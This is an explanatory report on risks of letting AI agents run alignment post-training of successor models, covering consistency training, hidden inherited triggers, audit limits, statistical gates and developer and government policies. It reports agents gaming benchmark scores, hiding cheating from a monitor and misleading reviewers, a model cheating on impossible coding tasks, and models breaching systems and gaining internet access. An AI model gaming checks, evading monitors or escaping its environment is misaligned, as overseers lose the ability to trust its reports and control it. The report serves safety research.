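### Training a model on its own answers

Most methods in the ten-failure study trained the target partly on its own outputs. This avoids importing another model's faults but may strengthen the target's own. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested that risk with 108 "model organisms", models they had deliberately given one of four faults. They made these from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

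In every example in the data for one of the faults, a user proposed a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the model confirmed it. Models trained on this data also tended to confirm wrong answers.

Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs. In self-refinement, for example, the model drafts an answer, improves it and trains on the improved version. In activation consistency training, the model learns to have the same internal state whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue.

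| Planted fault | Runs in which the fault decreased | Average change with activation consistency training, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 |
| Broad misalignment after narrow training | 72% | −17.2 |
| Reliance on accidental patterns in the data | 50% | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable a fault is. Sycophantic answers follow one pattern of praise and agreement, so making a model more consistent reinforces that pattern. Reward hacking takes many forms. In their comparison, a small and a large Llama model given the same prompts produced training answers that differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy.

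Africa and Mani also derive a condition for methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Such a method increases a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. Suppose 30% of answers are sycophantic and the model keeps the best of three. The chance of keeping a sycophantic answer is $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%, if sycophantic answers always score higher, and $0.3^3$, or about 3%, if they always score lower. In the experiments, though, the scores were mostly unrelated to the faults, so selection by score can't explain much of the effect. They attribute most of it to how the generated answers as a whole differ from the model's usual ones.

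That account fits reward hacking better than sycophancy. Training on a single unselected answer per prompt also reduced reward hacking, but it left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Self-refinement raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Something in the process of choosing or revising answers seems to increase sycophancy, but the experiments don't show what it is.

The results are more reassuring for successors that have already been through post-training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani think earlier studies succeeded in using consistency training against sycophancy because their models usually answered well when nobody pressed them. The method copies behaviour from easy cases to hard ones. If an earlier round of training has damaged behaviour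 in the easy cases, the method could copy that damage, and a repair that worked on one model could make its successor worse.

### Failures that the tests miss

A fault must get past the developer's tests to reach the next agent, and it can if it appears only in special circumstances. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then had it continue lists of numbers. Three student models learned from the teacher model's probabilities on about 90,000 of these lists, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, compared with a teacher rate of 95.5%. They never did so on prompts with a male name or no name, so a developer who tested only those prompts would miss the fault.

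The set-up made this transfer easier than it would usually be. Dubiński and colleagues trained only part of each model, and kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher. A student that learned from the numbers alone, without the probabilities, needed about 3.4 million examples before it first answered in French. But the experiment shows that a model can inherit both a behaviour and its trigger from data that contain neither.

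An audit can also miss a failure because the failure is rare. The Petri audits of the larger open models used 548 conversations. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a thousand, an audit of that size has a $0.999^{548}$, or about 58%, chance of missing it. Over a million real conversations, the same failure would occur about a thousand times. An audit designed to provoke the failure would be more likely to find it, but someone would have to suspect the failure already to design one.

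Training against one fault can introduce another that the developer isn't measuring. After consistency training, Africa and Mani ran StrongREJECT, the test of help with harmful requests, which none of their methods targeted. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Because a score near zero can hardly fall, the size of the increase is more informative than the number of runs in which it rose. A developer who measured only reward hacking would often have seen an improvement and missed this increase.

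Measuring each failure with several benchmarks helps, since agents that optimised for a single benchmark found fixes that didn't generalise. It doesn't help with failures that no benchmark measures, and a more capable successor may have some that its predecessors couldn't have had. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if agents also design the benchmarks, a flaw in one benchmark will affect all later research that optimises for it.

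Agents also sometimes game a score, raising it without improving the model. In the ten-failure study, the monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for this. Gaming also occurred on PostTrainBench and in the weak-to-strong study, where Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented it only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of research. Gaming may be more common on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. If a gamed result goes undetected, the successor still has the fault, but the developer believes it is fixed.

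### Errors that agents and reviewers share

People or other agents can review the research before anyone uses it, but they may miss the same errors that the agent missed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains how this could lead to disaster even if no agent is scheming.

Before a developer hands over alignment research, it needs an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.

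The next premise is that such an assessment depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and have to judge how much these reveal. They also have to combine many results whose errors may be related.

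The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents do it. People make such errors themselves, and agents that learn from people's feedback learn from the same flawed judgements.

Bowkis and colleagues then give five reasons why an agent's errors should be harder to catch than a person's. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals the purpose of a test to the model being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors coincide more often than those of different people. Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and links between errors are harder to spot. Finally, solutions for very capable systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

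In most fields, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. A mistake in alignment research matters more because it may come to light only after the developer has deployed a misaligned model. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do alignment research tasks well the first time, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to train them to do so.

An invented example shows how much related errors can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers examine it and all find it safe. Each paper would certainly find an honest model safe, and would wrongly clear a scheming one half the time. If their errors are independent, the probability of scheming falls to

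$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5^{10}}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5^{10}} \approx 0.02\%.$$

If all ten papers rest on one assumption, and so are right or wrong together, they count as one paper. The probability is then $0.1 / 0.9$, or about 11%. In both cases, every paper may have reported its own result correctly.

This is an argument rather than a measurement, and its weakest part is the comparison with people. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in agents' research and in human research of the same kind. But the point about shared weights already applies in practice. In the ten-failure study, both the research agents and the monitor that read their code ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The 39 flagged methods are therefore the ones that another copy of the same model noticed, and the true number could be higher.

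Chen and colleagues reply that their kind of research avoids the problem because it uses a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a fix works. That is a good answer to the worry about persuasive write-ups, since an agent can't raise its score on a fixed test by arguing well. The held-out tests give further protection.

But the reply covers less than it seems to. People still had to decide that the benchmarks measured the right thing, which is one of the judgements Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Some of the benchmarks and the Petri audits also use a language model as a grader, so that model's blind spots can affect the score directly. A good score in one setting doesn't guarantee that a method is useful, as the trial of the Bayes method on Claude Sonnet 4 showed. Above all, a benchmark can show that a model became less sycophantic, but someone still has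 to judge whether the model is safe enough to take over the research.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives a more hopeful account, which sorts research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" work, a clear measurement either improves or doesn't. In "normal science", people check hypotheses against experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, they can do little except think about the argument. The agents in the ten-failure study did mostly number-go-up work.

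Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Agents could do much of this research early and use the results to improve methods for checking conceptual work. For example, they might study how a model's behaviour on tasks that people can check predicts its behaviour on tasks that they can't. He is also somewhat reassured that developers will want to solve similar problems they face in automating other sciences, although those solutions might come too late.

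Bowkis and colleagues would accept much of Carlsmith's plan, but they see hard judgements within the experimental work too. Even a flawless experiment on today's models can leave open what its results imply for a more capable one. Physicists could get such questions wrong for a while without serious harm. For Carlsmith's plan to succeed, therefore, checks developed on weaker models must still work on stronger ones, and the developer must find out whether they do before relying on them.

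His essay also covers two ways to fail that better checking alone might not prevent. A scheming agent could sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas, so error-free work wouldn't prove that it had done its best. Even trustworthy agents may not have enough time, computing power or data to finish the work before more capable models arrive.

### Losses over ten rounds

Small losses add up if nothing repairs them. Suppose each round loses 2% of the intended behaviour the previous model still had. After ten rounds, $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, is left. If checks catch four in five faults before they reach the successor, each round loses only 0.4%, and about 96% is left after ten rounds.

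Suppose the checker shares the agent's blind spots and can never recognise half of the faults. It still catches four fifths of the other half, so each round loses 1.2% and about 89% is left after ten rounds. Checking now adds 7 percentage points instead of 14. Repeating the check with the same model would raise the result only to 90%, because it can't recognise five sixths of the faults that got through the first time.

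These figures assume a constant loss rate. A successor that has lost some of its intended behaviour may also do worse research and miss more faults, which would raise the rate. If the loss starts at 2% and grows by a quarter each round, only about half of the intended behaviour is left after ten rounds without checks. The rate could also fall, since a new pretraining run would remove many hidden traits, and aligned teachers repaired most of the damage in the experiments by Askin and colleagues. A developer can make such a repair only if it still has a sound model, or sound data, from before the fault appeared.

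## Limits built into the training process

A developer can build limits into the training process to slow it down, restrict what the agents can change, or make it harder for faults to reach the next model.

| Limit | Slows the loop | Restricts what changes | Keeps out inherited faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents supply data but not methods | No | Partly | Hardly |
| A fixed list of behaviours to change | No | Partly | No |
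| Tests held by a separate evaluator | Hardly | No | Partly |
| Gates on capability and over-refusal | Hardly | Partly | Large losses only |
| A return to a fixed reference model each round | Yes | No | Partly |
| Proposals that people can check | A little | No | Partly |
| Human approval before a real training run | Yes | Yes, if reviewers understand the change | Partly |
| A cap on rounds without independent evaluation | Yes | No | Partly |

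### Restricting what agents may change

When agents may supply only data, as in Claude Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8, people have less to inspect. This restriction can greatly limit what agents achieve, since agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning made little progress on sycophancy. Agents still have considerable power under it, as Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap with data alone.

One of the restricted runs on sycophancy used a stricter rule. Agents could choose which public datasets to mix and which rows to keep, but they could not change the rows or write their own. The results were not measurably worse than when agents built their own data, and people can trace a public row to its source. But an agent can pass on a preference just by choosing rows, as the experiments with logit-linear selection showed.

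Limiting training to a fixed list of behaviours is harder than limiting changes to software. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent that can adjust only three settings of its own software, such as its step budget, and a program can block every other change. A training run cannot be confined in this way, because all of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights. Consistency training, for example, made models more helpful with harmful requests, even though none of the methods targeted that. The developer therefore also has to test behaviours that are not on the list, and reject a model if those behaviours get worse.

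Failures that are not on the list also go unrepaired, including new ones that have no benchmark yet. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast such failures, using what developers knew about each past generation to predict the faults of the next. People would still have to decide what to add to the list, because agents that could extend it themselves would no longer be limited by it.

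### Keeping the tests away from the agents

The separate evaluator in the ten-failure study seems to have kept its test data hidden, since none of the confirmed cheating attempts involved reading it. One modest drawback is that agents can't see which questions their model got wrong, so they learn less from each attempt.

Agents can still learn about a test from their scores. After hundreds of submissions, the leading method may work better on those particular questions than on the failure they represent. The agents never received the held-out scores, which prevented this on the held-out tests, but the researchers used those scores to choose which methods to audit. A developer that did the same in every round would gradually optimise for its held-out test, even if no agent ever saw it. It would need to write and check new questions from time to time.

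### How small a loss a gate can detect

The capability gate in the ten-failure study rejects a model only if its 95% confidence interval on some test lies entirely below the untrained model's. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the interval extends on each side by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 200 questions and 70% accuracy, a 95% confidence interval extends about 6.4 points on either side of the measured score. Two intervals this wide overlap unless the scores differ by nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues likewise say that their gate misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. Detecting a 2-point drop by the same rule would require intervals that extend only 1 point on either side, which takes about 8,000 questions.

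Chance also affects the measured drop. If the errors in the two scores are independent, a model that has really lost 5 points fails this gate about one time in 20, and a model that has lost 13 points fails about half the time.

The developer can do much better with the same questions, because both models answer all of them. Let $d$ be the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, and $\Delta$ the drop in the score. The standard error of the drop is then

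$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the trained model gets 7% of the questions newly wrong and 5% newly right, a net loss of 2 points. Distinguishing that loss from zero takes about 1,150 questions instead of 8,000. With 200 questions and the same share changing between right and wrong, the smallest detectable drop is about 5 points.

This would have mattered in the ten-failure study, where five of the ten winning fixes lowered instruction-following by 9.5 to 12 points on 200 prompts. A paired comparison would have flagged a fall of 9.5 points even if the trained and untrained models had disagreed on 40% of the prompts, so a paired gate would probably have rejected those five. But it would also reject an unharmed model about 2.5% of the time on each test, while the original gate would almost never do so.

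A gate of this kind also passes any model that the test doesn't show to be worse, so a smaller test makes passing easier. TRUST, the system that Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, reverses the burden of proof by accepting an update only when there is enough evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a chosen margin.

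TRUST also limits errors over many rounds. The developer sets a budget for the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse. With a 10% budget and ten rounds, the first round by default gets a tenth of the budget, or 1%. The system then tests the new version question by question and keeps a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1 and grows when the new version does well. If the new version is unacceptably worse, the measure has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the system accepts the update only if the measure reaches 100. If it accepts the first update, the second round gets 2% and the measure has to reach only 50, because a mistake would now be one of two accepted updates.

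In tests on three tasks with two models, a simple gate accepted any update that raised the validation score, and 45.6% of the updates it accepted made the agent worse. With TRUST, a statistical gate, only 2.8% did, and the final gain was also larger than with the other statistical gates. These agents changed their prompts, memory and tools rather than a model's weights, so the experiment did not test the gates in post-training.

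The guarantee also assumes a limit on how much reusing questions inflates later scores, and a determined agent might exceed it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* warns that the agent proposing changes may exploit any slack in the statistics, and does not prove that its own combination of methods is safe. The statistics can also be too strict. *SGM* (2025), which describes a similar gate, notes that rejecting every proposal avoids all harmful changes, so a developer also has to count the good changes that a gate rejects and the resources spent testing them.

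Other side effects need their own gates, and each gate can miss something. In the runs on larger open models, the coherence gate counted a response as broken if it had fewer than three words or if less than 40% of its words were distinct. This catches babble, but a model that always gave the same polite, evasive answer would pass. Only the over-refusal gate could catch such a model, but that gate also rejected the highest-scoring models.

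### Gates that also reject gains

All of these gates reject losses in capability, so they protect the successor's usefulness but do not limit self-improvement. For example, the capability gate in the August 2026 study would pass a model even if alignment training happened to make it twice as good at research.

A two-sided gate would reject a model whose ability had changed by more than a set margin in either direction. The developer would have to show that any change was small, which takes more data than merely failing to detect a change. If the margin were 2 points and the model disagreed with the one it was compared to on 12% of the questions, a model whose ability had not changed would need about 2,600 questions for an 80% chance of passing. The questions would also have to measure research ability, which general-knowledge and school mathematics questions hardly do. A test such as PostTrainBench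 comes closer, but its scores vary so much between runs that the developer would need many runs to show that a change was small.

Measured ability also depends on the prompt. On PostTrainBench, a few worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the base models' score without any training, so a fix that only taught a model the answer format could look like a large gain. The developer would have to test both versions with the best prompts it could find. A two-sided gate also gives agents a reason to make a model look weak, because an agent could pass by training the model to do badly on the kind of question in the test while the model's ability rose in other areas.

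A developer could require alignment to improve by much more than capability, instead of forbidding capability gains. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the term "differential safety progress" for the advance of safety relative to general capability. It also shows that this is hard to measure, because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and researchers find it difficult to predict which ones will. A developer who used such a benchmark would count some of the capability gain as an alignment gain.

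The ratio can favor a method that achieves much less. Suppose the rule requires at least 10 points of alignment for each point of capability. A method that gains 20 points of alignment and 1 of capability has a ratio of 20, while one that gains 3 and 0.1 has a ratio of 30. The ratio is also sensitive to measurement error. If the first method's capability gain is measured with an error of 2 points either way, its true ratio could be below 7, which fails the rule. Capability might also not have risen at all, and then the ratio is meaningless.

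Subtracting the safety gain expected from capability avoids the last problem. If each point of capability usually brings 2 points on the safety test, and the first method raised capability by 1 point, then capability doesn't explain 18 of the 20 points that method gained on the safety test.

A required ratio of alignment gains to capability gains limits the total capability added across rounds only if the alignment scale stays fixed. A model that starts at 40 out of 100 on alignment has 60 points left to gain, so at ten to one the loop could add at most 6 points of capability. But if the developer rescales the remaining gap to 100 points in each round, an agent could close 20% of it every time, count that as 20 points, and be allowed 2 more points of capability per round indefinitely.

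No published proposal seems to require alignment to improve faster than capability before a developer can use a successor, so critics have had no such rule to respond to. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Capability Alignment Ratio", but this ratio is high when a system produces much better work with little drift from its original behaviour. A loop that quickly became more capable could therefore score very well.

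A useful alignment gain may be inseparable from a capability gain. A model that stops making claims its source doesn't support is more honest and also better at summarising. A model that ignores instructions hidden in a web page is safer and also a more reliable agent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that the same ability can help or harm depending on its use, as when the chemistry knowledge that makes a model a good tutor also helps someone do damage.

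This objection is right about only some failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that safety fine-tuning made agents less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have. For example, a model can learn to refuse disguised harmful requests without getting better at research. A developer could therefore cap only research ability and let other abilities rise. But even that cap would sometimes reject a fix the developer would want, because making the successor more honest also made it a better researcher.

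### Starting each round from the same model

If a developer trains each successor from the previous one, every change stays in the weights unless later training removes it. The developer could instead start each round from a closely studied reference model and train it on the latest data. Better data and recipes would still carry over, but accidental changes to the weights would not. The developer would have to repeat the earlier training in every round, and would need a new reference model whenever it pretrained a stronger model.

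*G-CAST* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that repeatedly retrains the model behind Yuancai, Alibaba's purchasing assistant for businesses, whose tools grew from 4 to 23 over four periods. Each round starts from the last accepted version rather than afresh, which would be wasteful for a product that changes this often. A new version replaces the last one only after tests on both new tasks and everything the assistant could already do.

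Small losses can add up over successive rounds of training. Suppose each round lowers the score by 2 points on a test whose gate detects only drops of 13 points or more. Every version passes when compared with the one before it, but the seventh has lost 14 points from the original and fails when compared with that. A developer can therefore train from the latest version and still test against a fixed one. The scoring has to stay fixed too. In G-CAST, the training reward changes as new tools arrive, so Yu, Kong and colleagues compare all versions using a single frozen reward.

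A fixed reference model can also help faults spread. Hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base, and a fixed reference means the agent and its successor always share one. Any fault in the reference itself would return in every round until someone found it.

### Written proposals and human approval

The mini-papers in the ten-failure study let a person check each method, but reading all 1,601 at 20 minutes each would take more than 500 hours. A model checked the methods instead, so people could concentrate on the winning ones.

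Some agents tried to hide their cheating. Of the 39 confirmed cases, 10 involved training data that copied a benchmark's format while the agent tried to avoid the monitor, and 8 involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer. One agent planned to put a user's false belief into its examples, as the benchmark did, and to "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of these methods reached the top three on a leaderboard. But the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they had stated their intentions openly, and a more careful agent might not do so. Chen and colleagues suggest training agents to be easier to monitor, but the developer would have to check that change to the agents as well.

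Simpler proposals would also be easier to check. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the methods' complexity, which rose during the search on every failure. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones scored little better, and sometimes worse. A developer could probably limit complexity without lowering scores much.

Humans can then approve only the method or dataset that the developer wants to use in a real training run. Sonnet 5's best dataset had about 2,400 examples, so at 30 seconds each a person could read all of it in 20 hours. The 300,000 preference pairs in Tülu 3 would take 2,500 hours. A small dataset is easier to supervise as well as cheaper, but reading it may not be enough. Training on OLMo 3's preference data produced sycophancy through differences between models that were invisible in the text. Reviewers would also need to see a model trained on the data and its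 results on tests that the agent had not optimised for.

Approval slows the loop more than most limits do. If searches took 60 hours, as Sonnet 5's did, and followed one another without a break, a developer could run almost 150 a year. With two weeks of review after each one, it could run about 22. Instant searches would raise that only to 26, so faster agents could hardly speed up the loop. The developer therefore has a reason to shorten the reviews or hand them to a model, which would probably share some of the agent's blind spots.

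### A cap on rounds without independent evaluation

A developer could instead let the loop run for a set number of rounds, then pause it until people outside the loop have tested the model. They would need tests that nobody had used to choose a method, and preferably a judge from a different model family. If each round lost 2% of the intended behaviour, a cap of five rounds would limit the loss to about 10% before the outside testers checked for it. The developer would also have to keep the last model that passed.

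There is little evidence about where to set the cap. Sahoo and colleagues suggest 5 to 7 cycles, because in their experiment most of the improvement came early and later gains brought more drift. But their cycles were repeated attempts by Qwen3-8B to improve its work on a single task, which is very different from training a successor. The paper is also inconsistent about the share of tasks that converged, giving 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

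A cap on rounds also doesn't limit how much happens in each round. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in a single search, and a developer could comply with the cap by making each round even longer. A limit on the number of scored attempts, or on how far the model's behaviour had moved from a fixed reference, would be harder to evade, since both apply directly to the choices and changes that let faults in.

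## Limits set by developers and governments

A developer can quietly drop a limit that it built into its own training process, but dropping a published policy attracts attention, and ignoring a law can bring penalties. To see whether existing policies and laws would restrain a loop made only of alignment work, suppose a developer lets agents run the alignment post-training of its next model. Research speeds up, although nobody intended it to, because the alignment work takes less time and the new model is a somewhat better researcher.

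### Company thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Version 3.0 could mean either that researchers become twice as productive or that AI capabilities improve twice as fast. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it means capabilities. That threshold is harder to reach, since researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for chips.

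OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces improvements as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024.

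The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One is for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress. The other is for AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a similar cost.

None of these definitions depends on why the developer does the research. Most depend on how fast AI capabilities improve, so agents that made models much safer but no more capable would not meet them. OpenAI's definition leaves unclear whether an agent that was superhuman only at alignment research would count as a superhuman research scientist.

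Development is unlikely to reach these thresholds just because agents speed up alignment work, since the rest of the process would take as long as before. Alignment post-training would have to take up at least half of development time for faster alignment work alone to double the overall pace, and at least 80% to increase it fivefold.

The thresholds apply to everything that AI contributes. If AI already makes progress 1.8 times as fast and alignment post-training takes up 20% of the remaining time, making that part ten times faster raises the overall speedup to about 2.2 times, which is above Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic may be close to this position. METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It isn't clear that METR measured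 exactly what the policy describes.

Crossing a threshold also doesn't necessarily stop the loop. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, partly because it saw little sense in stopping while competitors went ahead, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Its policy now says that it remains free to pause, which is much weaker. OpenAI's framework requires a halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. At High, the only safeguard it lists for self-improvement is stronger security. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. It is odd that the framework doesn't require the same for a model that can speed up AI research.

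A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical threshold would trigger too late, because seven months at five times the 2024 pace would already produce almost three years of progress. The post also objects that OpenAI judges for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that the framework doesn't define a "generational" improvement precisely enough to measure.

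The post proposes a halt once METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, passes two months. An independent body would do the evaluation. The rule would apply whatever the agents were working on, so it would cover alignment research. But the evaluators would need many tasks that take a skilled person two months or more, and such tasks are expensive to build and slow to run.

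OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also applying tougher safeguards when it scaled up post-training. If these safeguards also apply to alignment runs, they could cover agents that do alignment research on their successors' post-training better than a threshold on research speed would.

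### Safety cases before a training run

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the older frameworks looked mainly at finished models and not at their development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed to fill this gap with safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

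OpenAI's guidelines include several checks that would help in the test case. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, people and agents would review the training data, developers would set a limit on how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and automated graders would not see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run.

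The guideline most relevant to this loop is that if a model turns out to be misaligned, its developer should be able to trace everything it used the model for, such as writing data or scoring answers, and undo the effects where necessary. With records of that use, a developer that discovered a fault in its research agent would know which datasets and successors to examine. Undoing the effects would be harder, because even after deleting a dataset, the developer may have to retrain a model to remove what it learned from that data.

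But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which alignment agents hardly use. In the ten-failure study, two of 1,601 methods used it. A developer could run the whole search with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation without needing a safety case.

Altman's description is narrower still. In Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman concerned about artificial intelligence taking control over humans*, he says OpenAI prepares safety cases before runs "we expect to significantly increase capability". Nobody would expect an alignment run to do that, but the one in the test case does. Because the rule depends on what the developer expects, it can't catch an unexpected side effect like this one.

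OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers more of the process. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. An alignment research agent would therefore go through a review and work under a monitor. These measures should reveal an agent that tries to escape or cheat, but they are less likely to reveal that well-behaved agents are making each successor a better researcher, because no single session would look wrong.

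### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from working on any research-cluster job that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alignment research agents do both, so the pause would have stopped their work regardless of its purpose.

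OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Besides the break-in, OpenAI cited early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It prioritized safety and alignment as it moved work into more secure environments, and alignment work was among the first to resume, though it still had to meet the new security standard.

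OpenAI began a second pause on September 20, after a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited internet access. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

Both pauses were responses to breaches and possible cyberattacks, not to the speed of research. A research loop that stayed within its permissions would have lost a few weeks and then resumed.

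Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Dozens of technical staff had by then moved to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Delaying pretraining does not restrain a research loop that runs in post-training. Six weeks is long enough for 16 searches like Claude Sonnet 5's, and the extra staff could help run them. But the agents would have to work with the old base model for longer, which may limit how much research ability improves.

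### Speed limits on self-improvement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on full recursive self-improvement, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes that companies can build it safely.

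The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version. Unlike the thresholds, this rule depends on what the model is used for, and two reports from the same news agency describe the covered uses differently. In the Straits Times report, the wait applies before Anthropic uses a new model "to improve the capabilities of future AI models", which seems to exclude alignment work. In The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it applies to research "aimed at furthering the development of upcoming models", which could include alignment post-training.

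Even under the broader wording, the agents in the test case could go ahead, because they run on the current model, whose waiting period is over. The rule would only delay the use of the next model for research, and the current model could keep working in the meantime. Suppose the next model does in 10 days what takes the current one 12. A 14-day wait would then set the developer back a little over two days, and a 90-day wait would set it back 15. If the next model were five times as fast as the current one, the same waits would set the developer back about 11 and 72 days.

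So the rule has little effect when each round brings a small gain, but its effect grows with the gains. In Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei similarly compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction. But Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier. A developer could post-train the same base model repeatedly, gain a little research ability each time, and perhaps never trigger the wait.

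Amodei's fifth principle would allow the government to block the training or use of more capable models if safety had not kept up. In the test case, the evidence that safety had kept up would come from the agents' alignment work, and the government would permit the next increase in capability on that basis. A misleading audit score would then do more harm than it does today, because it would both hide a fault and lead the government to allow a more capable model.

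Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes critics who consider these limits too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control. Because such a ban applies to the AI that a loop produces, it would do little about a loop whose gains remained moderate.

OpenAI also proposed industry-wide limits on November 30. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To define the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other evaluations. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gives to the $i$-th token of a text, the perplexity over $N$ tokens is

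$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big).$$

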